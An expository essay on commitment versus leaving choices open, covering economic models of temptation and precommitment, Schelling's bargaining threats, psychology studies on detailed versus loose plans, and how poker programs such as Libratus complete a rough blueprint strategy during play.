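A planner may do better to decide now and make it hard to change her mind if one of the options will tempt her later, whether or not she gives in, or if other people will behave differently because the choice is open. In both cases, leaving the choice open can lower her expected payoff, whereas an extra option does no harm if she can simply ignore it.

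### Planning for a self who will disagree

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) found that people who discount a pleasure according to how far away it is generally won't follow their own plans for spending over time, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose a woman owns a cheese that is still ripening. Eating it would be worth 5 on Friday, 9 on Saturday or 16 on Sunday. She gives today's pleasures full weight and halves all later ones. On Friday, the three options are worth 5, 4.5 and 8 to her, so she plans to wait until Sunday. On Saturday, eating the cheese at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8, so she eats it.

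Strotz describes three ways of dealing with this conflict. A "spendthrift", whom economists now call naive, doesn't foresee it. She expects to wait until Sunday but eats the cheese on Saturday and gets 9. A sophisticated person considers only plans she will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. She knows on Friday that if she waits, she will eat the cheese on Saturday. That is worth only 4.5 to her on Friday, so she eats it at once and gets 5. The third person precommits by leaving the cheese with a neighbor until Sunday, and gets 16. In this example, a person who can't precommit does worse if she foresees the conflict than if she doesn't.

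The conflict disappears if she discounts at a constant rate. If she halved a pleasure's value for each day of delay, Saturday and Sunday would be worth 4.5 and 4 on Friday, and 9 and 8 on Saturday, so she would prefer Saturday on both days. Strotz proves that plans stay consistent only if the weight on a pleasure t days away has the form kᵗ, for some constant k.

He saw precommitment in Christmas savings clubs with low returns, and in his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months although he could have used the interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't precommit more often. He answered that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will also give something up to keep their options open.

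### Paying to avoid a temptation you would resist

The woman with the cheese wants to remove an option because she would otherwise take it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who wants to remove an option even though she would turn it down. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at noon. She values a menu A at

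U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y),

where u measures how good a meal looks in the morning and v measures how tempting it is at lunchtime.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, while the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to her. If it also serves the hamburger, she still chooses the vegetarian meal (10 against 7), but resisting the hamburger takes away 3, so the menu is worth 7. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would choose it (12 against 10), and the menu would be worth 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

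Kreps assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with "Set Betweenness", which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention temptations that add up, so that someone who could resist a hamburger or a pizza might find a menu with both worse than a menu with only one of them.

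The two theories also differ on whether removing an option makes a person better off. Strotz treats a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" with competing interests, so the Saturday self loses when the Friday self locks the cheese away. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all along and is better off when the hamburger is off the menu. In their model, an open choice can burden a planner even if she is sure to choose well.

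### A minimum with freedom above it

Locking everything away is a poor solution for someone who also expects to learn something useful. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, look for the best compromise. In their model, a person learns how urgent her present needs are, measured by θ, and then divides a sum of money between spending c and saving k. In advance, she wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), but when the time comes she will maximize θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1. A smaller β means a stronger temptation to spend.

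If someone else could verify her needs, θ, she could write a conditional plan that sets the right amount for each case. But only she will observe θ, so she has to either leave herself some choice or ignore what she learns.

Suppose she has $900, θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and U and W are natural logarithms. When θ is 1, she would now like to spend $450. With β = 0.8, she will spend $500 if nothing stops her. The best rule is to save at least $400 and choose freely above that.

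The minimum affects her whenever θ is above 1. In those cases θ averages 1.25, and the right amount to spend for a need of 1.25 is exactly $500. In general, the threshold θₚ above which the minimum applies satisfies

θₚ / β = the average of θ over all cases above θₚ.

Amador and colleagues explain why she should have no discretion when θ is at the top of its range. When θ is 1.3, she will want to spend as much as she would now approve for a need of 1.3 / 0.8 = 1.625, but no need is ever that urgent. Letting her spend more as θ rises further would only add to the overspending.

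The table compares the best minimum with complete freedom and with a fixed saving of $450. Each gain is how much her budget would have to increase for that alternative to be equally good.

| β | Best minimum saving | How often it binds | Gain over complete freedom | Gain over a fixed $450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $400 | 50% | $2 | $7 |
| 0.6 | $434 | 86% | $20 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $450 | Always | $43 | $0 |

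She loses little by leaving the choice open when temptation is mild, or by closing it when temptation is strong. If β is 0.5 or below, she should leave no gap.

Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum is part of the best rule whenever there is an upper limit to how urgent her needs can be. A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best rule if and only if

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

increases with θ up to θₚ, where f is the probability density of θ and F(θ) is the chance of a need no greater than θ. The example meets this condition because all needs are equally likely. In general, the density must not fall too steeply. At β = 0.8, it may fall by at most about 6 percent for each 1 percent increase in θ.

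If the density falls faster than that, she can do better by also forbidding a middle range of spending. People who would have spent an amount in that range then move to one of its ends. When milder needs are much more common, more of them move down than up, and the gain from those who spend less outweighs the loss from those who spend more.

A short list of permitted amounts sometimes works perfectly. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, and the right amounts to spend are $400 and about $491 respectively. If β is at least 0.82, she can allow herself only those two amounts and will pick the right one each time. If β is below two thirds, she should fix a single amount, because she would be too tempted to claim an urgent need.

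By the same reasoning, a planner should limit other later choices only on the side where she expects to go wrong. Someone who tends to overspend on trips can set a maximum price for the hotel and pick one on arrival, and Professor Procrastinate can promise a date for his review without deciding what it will say. Amador and colleagues apply their result to caps on government spending and to minimum schooling laws. Halac and Yared extend the model to governments whose economic shocks persist, and note that some discretion may be best because a fiscal constitution cannot spell out a policy for every contingency.

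### When someone else can exploit the gap

Even a person with perfect self-control can lose by leaving a choice open if a rival can predict what she will choose. Suppose a firm earns 10 if a competitor stays out of its market. If the competitor enters, the firm earns 5 by accommodating it and 2 by fighting a price war. The competitor gains 3 if the firm accommodates it, loses 2 in a price war, and gets nothing by staying out.

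If the firm leaves its response open, the competitor enters because it expects the firm to accommodate, which earns the firm 5, rather than fight, which earns it 2. If the firm commits in advance to fighting, the competitor stays out and the firm earns 10. Leaving the choice open therefore makes the firm 5 worse off, even though it would choose correctly after the competitor entered.

Writing "fight any entrant" into the firm's plan would fill the gap but wouldn't change what the competitor expects, because the firm would still gain by revising the plan after entry. The firm has to change its own incentives. For example, it could sign a contract that makes it pay a penalty of 4 if it accommodates an entrant. This would reduce its payoff from accommodation to 1, making fighting the better response.

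The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that bargainers can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

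The seller has to know about the bet, or the buyer gives up his flexibility for nothing. The seller might also pay the third party to cancel the bet. And if the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. The firm faces a similar risk. If the competitor enters anyway with probability q, perhaps because it never heard of the contract, the firm expects 10 − 8q from binding itself, which is better than 5 only if q is below 62.5 percent.

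An open choice can also deter people who would otherwise cooperate. Schelling points out that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because it lets the company make binding promises. Few people would lend money to a borrower who could decide later whether to repay it.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Vagueness usually weakens a threat. If the condition for carrying out a threat isn't defined exactly, both sides will have reason to agree afterwards that it wasn't met. Saying "we may respond" instead of "we will" also shows that the speaker has kept the power to decide. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out a threat.

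*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes an exception. A threat that *may* be carried out can be credible if the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A government may be unwilling to start a nuclear war over a small attack, but a limited war could grow into a nuclear one through accident or misunderstanding. The attacker then faces a risk that neither side can remove except by keeping the peace.

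Such a threat can also be less costly when it fails. Suppose the firm can arrange for a chance device to make it fight an entrant with probability π. The competitor's expected payoff from entering is 3(1 − π) − 2π, so it stays out if π is slightly above 60 percent. Raising π further gains the firm nothing and increases its expected loss if the competitor enters anyway.

| Chance that the competitor enters anyway | No threat | Certain to fight | 60% chance of fighting |
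|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

In the second row, only the partial threat is worth making. Schelling derives the same result in general terms, assuming the chance of failure does not depend on the size of the threat.

The firm has fixed the odds beforehand and given up the decision, so it has left no gap to fill in later. If it could overrule the device after the competitor entered, it would accommodate, and the competitor would know this.

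### Resolve instead of a lock

All these methods rely on something outside the person, such as a neighbor, a contract or a bet. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can sometimes stick to a plan without such help. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if another action looks better when the time comes. She would leave the cheese alone on Saturday because she had decided to eat it on Sunday.

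Philosophers disagree about whether a decision alone can give someone a reason to act. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) describes a person who is paid $30 now for agreeing to mow a lawn for the next ten weeks. Once he has the money, mowing brings him only effort, yet nobody would call him irrational for doing it. The philosopher David Gauthier holds that keeping such a commitment is rational if making and keeping it leaves you better off than never having made it. By this test, mowing is rational if the $30 is worth more to him than the effort.

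If the competitor enters, the firm that threatened a price war fails the test, because fighting would earn it 2 and it would have earned 5 without the threat. On Gauthier's principle the firm should back down, and a competitor who knows this will enter. So his version of resolve can support a promise, but a threat that would leave the firm worse off if carried out still needs a binding contract.

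Howard Sobel thinks Gauthier's view makes actions rational by magic. He suggests that a person might instead make a decision irrevocable by sheer will, as if mentally handcuffing herself to the stove so that she cannot answer the door. Mintoff replies that such a decision would no longer be an intention, because a person can reconsider an intention.

Bratman agrees with McClennen that we should judge habits of reconsidering plans by their long-run results, and that someone with good habits can be rational in following a plan without reconsidering it. But he limits this to cases where the person follows the plan out of habit, without deliberating. He worries that a broader rule would amount to what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman conjectures that McClennen's unrestricted version may still suit the design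 of an artificial planner with limited resources.

Bratman's restriction makes sense for a person facing a temptation alone. If she is in the habit of not reopening settled questions, she may never ask on Saturday whether to eat the cheese. The habit helps the firm less, because a competitor's arrival is the kind of event that makes people reconsider, and the competitor cannot see how resolute the firm is.

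Resolve also leaves a person free to respond to a real surprise, such as guests who arrive hungry on Saturday. But someone who overestimates her resolve is in the same position as Strotz's spendthrift. If the woman holds out only half the time, she gets 12.5 on average, so leaving the cheese with the neighbor is worth up to 3.5 to her.

### How to tell which case you are in

If a planner can already predict which way she will change her mind, that is a sign of temptation and a reason to set a limit. Someone waiting for a forecast doesn't know whether it will favor option A or option B, and if she did, she would have taken that into account already. The woman with the cheese, however, knows on Friday that she will want to eat it too soon, and that the change won't come from anything she learns.

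A person who wants to leave no choice for later should set her plan while the choice is still distant. Strotz would trust her to decide how much to save for the rest of her life, provided the plan starts a couple of years from now, because today's temptations then have no influence on the decision.

A planner can check whether someone else might exploit a gap by asking whether anyone would act differently if she closed it. The sea will not rise faster because London has yet to choose a new barrier, but a construction company might raise its price if it knows the city must build soon and has only one possible site. If closing the gap would change what others do, the planner also has to make sure that they will see the commitment and can still give way.

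One limit can sometimes deal with both problems. Schelling describes a board of directors that authorizes an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months. The agent cannot overpay even if tempted, and a seller who knows the limit gains nothing by holding out for more. The agent can still decide which repairs to ask for and when to move in.

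## Do people do better with detailed plans or loose ones?

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Kirschenbaum, Laura Humphrey and Sheldon Malett reported on a study-skills program for college students. Some students planned their studying day by day, others made looser plans for a month at a time, and the rest made no plans. The monthly planners improved their study habits most. Among the weaker students, the monthly planners also raised their grades more than the daily planners did. At a follow-up one year later, the monthly planners were still getting better grades, and most of the daily planners had given up planning.

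One likely reason is that daily plans fail more often. If a student has an 80 percent chance of keeping to each day's schedule, only 21 percent of her weeks will go entirely to plan (0.8⁷). A student with a monthly plan can move Tuesday's reading to Thursday without breaking the plan. But the trials can't confirm this, because the two kinds of plan also differed in how much time they covered and how much work they took to write. Daily plans might have worked just as well for anyone who kept making them.

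### If-then plans

A much larger body of research, on "implementation intentions", favors specific plans. These plans take the form "if I am in situation Y, then I will do X". According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), the "if" part specifies when and where to act on a goal, and the "then" part specifies how. Someone who wants to exercise more might plan, "If I leave the office on Tuesday, then I will walk to the gym."

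The 2006 meta-analysis *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, combined 94 tests of if-then plans, with more than 8,000 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people had rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted to reach the goal.

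These results conflict with Kirschenbaum's less than they seem to. The 2006 analysis tested whether an if-then plan adds anything to a bare goal, not whether a detailed plan beats a loose one. An if-then plan is also very short. The Tuesday plan settles when to set off for the gym, but leaves open which exercises to do, how long to stay and what happens on Wednesday. The finding about the if-then form does come from comparing kinds of plan, but mostly across separate experiments that may have differed in other ways.

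An if-then plan can prompt a person to reconsider a decision. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, report that people who had made an if-then plan to deliberate adjusted their decisions more when new information became available. Naming a situation in advance makes it come to mind more easily, which would help someone who has left a gap in a plan notice when to fill it.

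Masicampo and Baumeister (2012), in *Committed But Closed-Minded*, found that specific plans can also make people miss better opportunities to reach the same goal. Bratman's compatibility filter would cause the same problem if its override were set too strictly.

Suppose a woman with only a loose intention to exercise does so on half of all days. If she plans to go at six o'clock, she goes on 80 percent of the days when six o'clock is free. When it isn't free, she might fall back on exercising half the time, in which case the plan can only help. But if having a plan makes her overlook other times, so that she goes on only 20 percent of those days, the plan helps only if six o'clock is free more than half the time. If it is free on 90 percent of days, she exercises on 74 percent of days. If it is free on 40 percent, she exercises on 44 percent, less than she would with no fixed time.

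### Paying people to keep to a schedule

In *Creating Exercise Habits Using Incentives* (2020), Beshears, Lee and colleagues tested a similar trade-off with 2,508 Google employees at seven American offices. Every participant chose a two-hour window for weekday workouts and received a reminder 15 minutes before it began. For four weeks, "flexible" groups earned $3 or $7 for each day they exercised at the company gym, at any time. "Routine" groups earned the same amounts only if they started within their window. A control group of 132 people got the reminders but no money for exercising.

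The table shows gym visits per week, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each payment scheme to the control group's average.

| Group | During the four paid weeks | In the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Routine, $3 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Routine, $7 | 1.80 | 0.94 |
| Flexible, $3 | 1.69 | 0.97 |
| Flexible, $7 | 2.00 | 1.04 |

The flexible groups went more often while the payments lasted. Afterwards, their lead shrank to 0.10 visits a week, which was only marginally significant. But they were 6 percentage points more likely to go at least once in a given week, and that difference was clear.

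People who exercise more in one month tend to exercise more in the next, so Beshears and colleagues also compared two groups that had exercised about equally often during the paid weeks. Afterward, attendance fell by 0.14 visits a week more in the $7 routine group than in the $3 flexible group. Research on habits had suggested the opposite, because the routine group had practiced going at a regular time.

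The routine payments did create routines. Among people who still went to the gym in the month after the payments, 55 percent of visits in the routine groups fell within the chosen window, compared with 47 percent in the flexible groups. But some visits inside the window replaced visits at other times. During the paid weeks, the $7 routine group made 0.96 more visits a week inside the window than the control group and 0.21 fewer outside it.

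Participants also chose their windows poorly. In the groups with no financial reason to keep to them, only about half of all visits fell inside the chosen window, and 64 percent of the people who went to the gym could have picked one that matched their visits better.

Beshears and colleagues explain the results with a model in which visiting at the routine time makes later visits at that time more attractive, and visiting at other times does the same for later visits at other times. In the model, paying only for routine visits works better if, without payment, people would often go at the routine time and seldom at others. Flexible payments work better if both kinds of visit are equally common, as they were in the control group. The model predicts that routine payments would do better where the best time to act is the same every day. The experiment doesn't support that prediction, since Beshears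 and colleagues found no subgroup in which routine payments clearly did better.

The advantage of flexible payments lasted through the tenth week after the payments stopped but was no longer significant between weeks 11 and 40. The participants were volunteers who made up about a tenth of the eligible staff, and the main data covered only the company's gyms. Beshears and colleagues could not rule out that exercise elsewhere made up for the extra 0.14 drop.

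The experiment also tested payments more than plans. Everyone, including the flexible groups, had a planned time and a reminder, but the routine groups were paid nothing if they went at another time. So the result is evidence against penalizing departures from a plan, but it provides little evidence on whether having a planned time helps.

### Do people look ahead at all?

A loose plan leaves choices for later, so choosing a good loose plan requires some idea of how those choices will turn out. *Do people plan ahead?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2003) reports that some people failed to plan ahead even in a task so simple that the researchers found it hard to believe anyone would fail.

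Their larger study, *Do People Plan?* (2006), used a game with two choices. The player chooses Up or Down, a random draw follows, the player chooses again, and a second draw determines the prize. In one version of the game, the prizes in pounds were:

| First choice | All possible prizes | Average | Prizes left if the second choice is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8, 13, 16, 8, 6, 20, 6, 18 | 11.88 | 16, 8, 6, 20 | 12.50 |
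| Down | 15, 17, 2, 4, 20, 8, 8, 0 | 9.25 | 15, 17, 20, 8 | 15.00 |

Up looks better to someone who treats all eight prizes as equally likely, but Down is better for anyone who realizes that she will avoid the poor prizes when she makes her second choice. Someone who picks Up is valuing a partial plan by averaging over all the ways she could complete it, including ones she would never choose.

The researchers gave 55 people four such games each, with different prizes every time. They made the right second choice 97 percent of the time but the right first choice only 34 percent of the time. Twenty-three people never made the right first choice, and seven always did. Practice did not help. In another version, one player made the first choice and a partner with the same payoff made the second. The first players in these 26 pairs were right 31 percent of the time, so people anticipated a partner's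 choice no better than their own.

The most surprising result came from 45 people who had to make their first choice and, at the same time, commit to a second choice for either result of the first draw. Bone and colleagues expected this to make them think harder, but only 33 percent of their first choices were right. The number of people who chose correctly rose modestly over the four games, from 13 to 18. Bone and colleagues speculate that the players worked out what they would do after the option they had picked, but never considered what they would have done after the other one. The players had to write only what game theorists call a reduced strategy, which leaves out the choices that would follow the rejected option. They needed to consider those choices to see that their first choice was wrong.

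These figures may make people look more shortsighted than they are in ordinary life. The researchers designed every game so that failing to look ahead would lead to the wrong answer, which is why the players did worse than a coin toss. In real decisions, the option that looks best at first glance is often the best one.

Hey and Knoll (2006), in *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, found milder results with 92 people and a longer game. The game had three choices and 64 possible prizes, and people played it four times, with on-screen notepads for keeping track. Hey and Knoll estimated that 58 percent of people planned to the end, 42 percent did not plan at all, and almost nobody looked just one choice ahead.

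That estimate depends on a model in which people sometimes slip and choose what they didn't intend. In the half of the experiment where the first choice mattered, players made that choice correctly in 56 percent of games but followed the best route to the end in only 35 percent. In the model, slips account for much of the difference, with a 29 percent chance of one at the second choice. Hey and Knoll conclude that planners carry out their plans almost perfectly, but the model assumes the same chance of slipping for planners and non-planners.

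### Answering in advance and answering on the spot

Game theorists often assume that players would make the same choices whether they decided everything beforehand or as the game went on. Experimenters can test this by having some people state a response to each move the other player could make, while others respond after seeing the actual move. People in the first group, whose procedure is called the strategy method, are in effect making a small, complete contingent plan.

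*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviews 29 comparisons between asking people to state a response to every possible case in advance and letting them respond to the case that arises. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine gave mixed results. Differences seemed more likely when people had only a few responses to state, so having to plan for more cases doesn't seem to be what changes people's answers.

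Several of the clearest differences involved punishment. In a game studied by Brosig and colleagues, a player who had been treated selfishly could give up 2 German marks to take 14 away from the other player. This was done by 42 percent of those who responded on the spot and none of those who answered in advance. In their own earlier experiment, Brandts and Charness found that people punished a deceptive partner 56 percent of the time on the spot and 28 percent of the time in advance.

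People can also be more generous when they decide in the moment than when they decide in advance. Marco Casari and Timothy Cason had one player choose whether to entrust money to another, who could then return some of it. The second player returned an average of 12.6 units when deciding after seeing the first player's choice, and 7.4 when deciding before seeing it.

Answers given in advance are sometimes more orderly. Amnon Rapoport and Mark Fuller had buyers and sellers trade for 25 rounds and then list a bid for each of 25 possible values. The lists closely matched their earlier bids and contained fewer inconsistencies, such as offering less for something worth more. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants, found that answering in advance did not change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. But it made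 them less likely to reward a partner who had failed to cooperate, or to reject a fair offer. The paper interprets this as people making fewer mistakes.

People can write short contingent plans, and what they write is usually close to what they would have done anyway. This is consistent with the results of Bone and colleagues, whose players were also good at choosing a response to each situation but failed to take those responses into account when deciding what to do first. The experiments can't show that people could write a plan for thousands of situations, since even Rapoport and Fuller's traders had only 25 values to cover, and had practiced.

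### Task length, predictability and temptation

None of the experiments described here separately varied the length of the task, the predictability of its circumstances and the strength of temptation, so any explanation that reconciles their results is partly conjecture.

The length of the task may explain why Kirschenbaum's students did better with monthly plans even though if-then plans help so reliably. An if-then plan often covers one action that a person might otherwise forget or put off. A student with a daily schedule has to follow it for dozens of days over a whole course, and replan after each failure. Masicampo's advice, which is his opinion rather than the result of a trial, fits this explanation. In an article from Wake Forest University, he says that specific planning works best for less complex goals, and suggests breaking a larger resolution into steps. He also recommends choosing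 goals that don't depend on other people's actions, and opportunities that are likely to occur.

The evidence about predictability is better, because the windows Google employees chose were often a poor guide to when they exercised. Under the model, a nurse on a fixed shift might benefit more from a set time than an engineer whose meetings move every day, but confirming this would take an experiment with both kinds of worker.

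It is harder to tell whether detailed plans help people resist temptation. If-then plans help people who already want to reach a goal, which suggests that they remove small obstacles to acting rather than supply a missing motive. The punishment experiments suggest that calm people underestimate how strongly they will respond when provoked. Someone who expects to regret an angry reply could decide beforehand how to respond, but the players in these experiments could not change their advance answers, and an angry person outside the laboratory usually can. In an experiment by Theo Offerman and colleagues, when the experimenters had recommended a harsh strategy, 8 of 30 choices departed from the strategy the player had submitted, compared with 3 of 31 without a recommendation. Players who departed from the harsh strategy typically relented and cooperated. The numbers are small, but they suggest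 that people may not keep to a detailed plan that someone else wrote.

If these conjectures are right, someone who wants to exercise more should set a time for the next session, choose a backup time in case they miss it, and leave the following weeks open. A fair test would compare this plan with a full schedule and with no set times. It would include both people with regular hours and people with irregular ones, and would pay all participants for exercising, regardless of when they did it.

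## Does a rough strategy completed during play hold up against a strong opponent?

Games test unfinished plans more cleanly than gyms do, because every game ends with a score and the opponent is looking for the plan's weaknesses. In a small game, a computer can also calculate the most damaging reply to a strategy. A strategy's "exploitability" is how much more it loses to that reply than a perfect strategy would lose to the most damaging reply against it. A program can win every match and still be highly exploitable if no opponent has found the reply that hurts it most.

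Most of the evidence comes from no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with two private cards per player, up to five shared cards, four rounds of betting and almost no restriction on the size of bets. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a "big blind" (a forced opening bet) per hand, abbreviated mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand of the two-player game would lose 750 mbb.

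### A rough strategy for the whole game

The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for any computer to go through even once. Designers therefore shrink the game by having the program treat a $101 bet as a $100 bet and group similar hands together. The program then solves the smaller game by playing against itself. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much better the actions it rejected would have done, and it chooses the better ones more often from then on. The result is a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint strategy.

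*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, a program that started with a rough strategy, called a blueprint, and completed it during play. The blueprint was detailed for the first two rounds of betting, but for the last round it sorted the 2.4 billion possible situations into 1.25 million groups and treated the roughly 1,900 situations in each group alike. Libratus never played that part of the blueprint. When a hand reached the third round, it built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, with no grouping of cards, and solved it while its opponent waited.

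A blueprint gives an action for every situation, but its designers left gaps in the detail for the program to fill in during play. In the later rounds, the program uses the blueprint only to estimate what each hand is worth, and a rough strategy can do this well even if it plays badly. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives an example from a smaller poker game. A model 0.02 percent of the game's size produced strategies that could lose 112 mbb in one seat and 21 mbb in the other. Yet its estimate of the second seat's value was 35 mbb, close to the true figure of 37.

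### Why a gap cannot be filled in isolation

In chess or Go, both players see the board, so a program can work out the best move without asking how the position arose. Hidden information changes this, as Brown and Sandholm show with a coin toss that only player 1 sees. She can sell the coin, which brings her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if tails. Or she can play, and player 2 guesses how it landed. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

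Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the time. Playing is then worth the same to player 1 as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and she averages zero. If he always guessed tails, she could play with heads and sell with tails, and average $0.25. If he always guessed heads, she could do the opposite and average $0.75.

If the selling prices are reversed, so that tails brings $0.50 and heads costs $0.50, player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the guessing game itself is unchanged. He cannot work out how to guess without knowing what player 1 could have gotten by selling.

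Suppose his blueprint is to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit, which gives player 1 $1. The blueprint also predicts that she will play 75 percent of the time with heads and 50 percent with tails. If so, a coin she plays has a 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 60 percent, chance of being heads, and a program that relied on this prediction would always guess heads. But player 1 doesn't have to follow the blueprint. Against that program, she can sell every heads, play every tails, and average $0.75, compared with at most $0.50 against the blueprint. Researchers call relying on the blueprint's prediction in this way "unsafe" subgame solving, where a subgame is the part of the game that remains.

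Player 2 loses because he relies on a prediction about his opponent, which she can make wrong by choosing differently. This differs from the case of the firm that couldn't commit to a price war, which lost because its rival predicted its choice correctly.

### Giving away no more than the blueprint did

"Safe" subgame solving adds an imaginary offer before the subgame starts. Instead of playing, player 1 may take the amount she could have won in the subgame against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 2 looks for a strategy that gives her no reason to refuse. If he guesses heads with probability q and never forfeits, playing is worth 1 − 2q to her with heads and 2q − 1 with tails, so any q between 50 and 75 percent is safe. The Maxmargin method chooses 62.5 percent, which gives her $0.25 less than the offer in both cases.

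Brown and Sandholm found that this is stricter than necessary. Player 1 can get $0.50 by selling heads, so player 2 can let the value of playing heads rise from $0 to $0.50 without making it better than selling. The safe range then runs from 25 to 75 percent and includes the perfect strategy. Choosing the largest margin within this range gives 50 percent.

| How player 2 responds | Chance of guessing heads | Most player 1 can average |
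|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (sometimes forfeits) | 50% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin, allowing for the sale | 50% | $0.25 |
| Perfect play | 25% | $0 |

If playing could lead to several subgames, player 2 would have to divide the allowance among them. Otherwise, the concessions could add up to more than $0.50 and make it worthwhile to play with heads.

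The guarantee is that the completed strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, whatever the opponent does. It covers average results rather than single hands, and it applies only to two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. It does not guarantee any improvement, and the earliest safe method could return the blueprint unchanged, including its forfeits.

Libratus gave up part of this guarantee. It based its imaginary offers on estimates of what the opponent would get against the best possible completion, instead of what she could get against the blueprint. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than that best completion. In theory the result can be worse than the blueprint, but it was usually better in tests. The table gives exploitability in mbb for a shortened form of hold'em, with blueprints that sorted hands into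 different numbers of groups.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Best method with estimates | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Finishing the roughest blueprint during play made it almost as hard to exploit as the finest blueprint used without this step. Finishing the finest blueprint during play also helped, so the work done beforehand still mattered. Unsafe solving did well with the two rougher blueprints but made the finest one almost ten times more exploitable.

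An opponent can also make a bet that the blueprint leaves out. In another test, the blueprint included responses to bets of half the pot and the whole pot, but the opponent bet three quarters of the pot. Rounding the bet to one of those two sizes left the program exploitable by 1,465 mbb. Solving the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included reduced that to 119 mbb.

### Three poker matches

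In 2015 a team of professionals beat the poker program Claudico by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Within two years, programs that worked out much of their play during the hand were beating professionals.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb) | Computing during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | One graphics card |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 100 processors |
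| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at the same table | 10,000 | 48 | 2 processors |

These margins don't rank the programs, because the opponents and the games differed.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that played without a blueprint. At every decision, the program solved a small part of the game, usually in under five seconds, and used neural networks to estimate the value of whatever came later. The researchers had trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations. They also searched for profitable replies to DeepStack's strategy and to those of four older programs, which relied on simplified versions of the game. The search beat each older program by more than 3,000 mbb, four times what that program would have lost by folding every hand. It found no way to beat DeepStack, though a more thorough search might have.

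Only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. It beat those 11 by 394 mbb. Brown and Sandholm object that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown it could beat the best earlier programs.

Libratus played specialists for 20 days, with $200,000 in prize money as an incentive for them. Its designers also measured how much completing the strategy during play helped. Against Baby Tartanian8, the leading earlier program, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb when it used only its blueprint and won by 63 ± 28 mbb when it also solved subgames. Each night of the human match, Libratus filled gaps in its blueprint by computing replies to some of the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that the blueprint handled worst.

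*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes Pluribus, which played six-player poker using a blueprint that took eight days and 12,400 processor-core hours to compute and cost about $144. Pluribus followed the blueprint only in the first round of betting, then searched for 1 to 33 seconds at a time. It won by an average of 48 mbb with a standard error of 25, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. In a second experiment, two professionals played separately against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 mbb over 10,000 hands.

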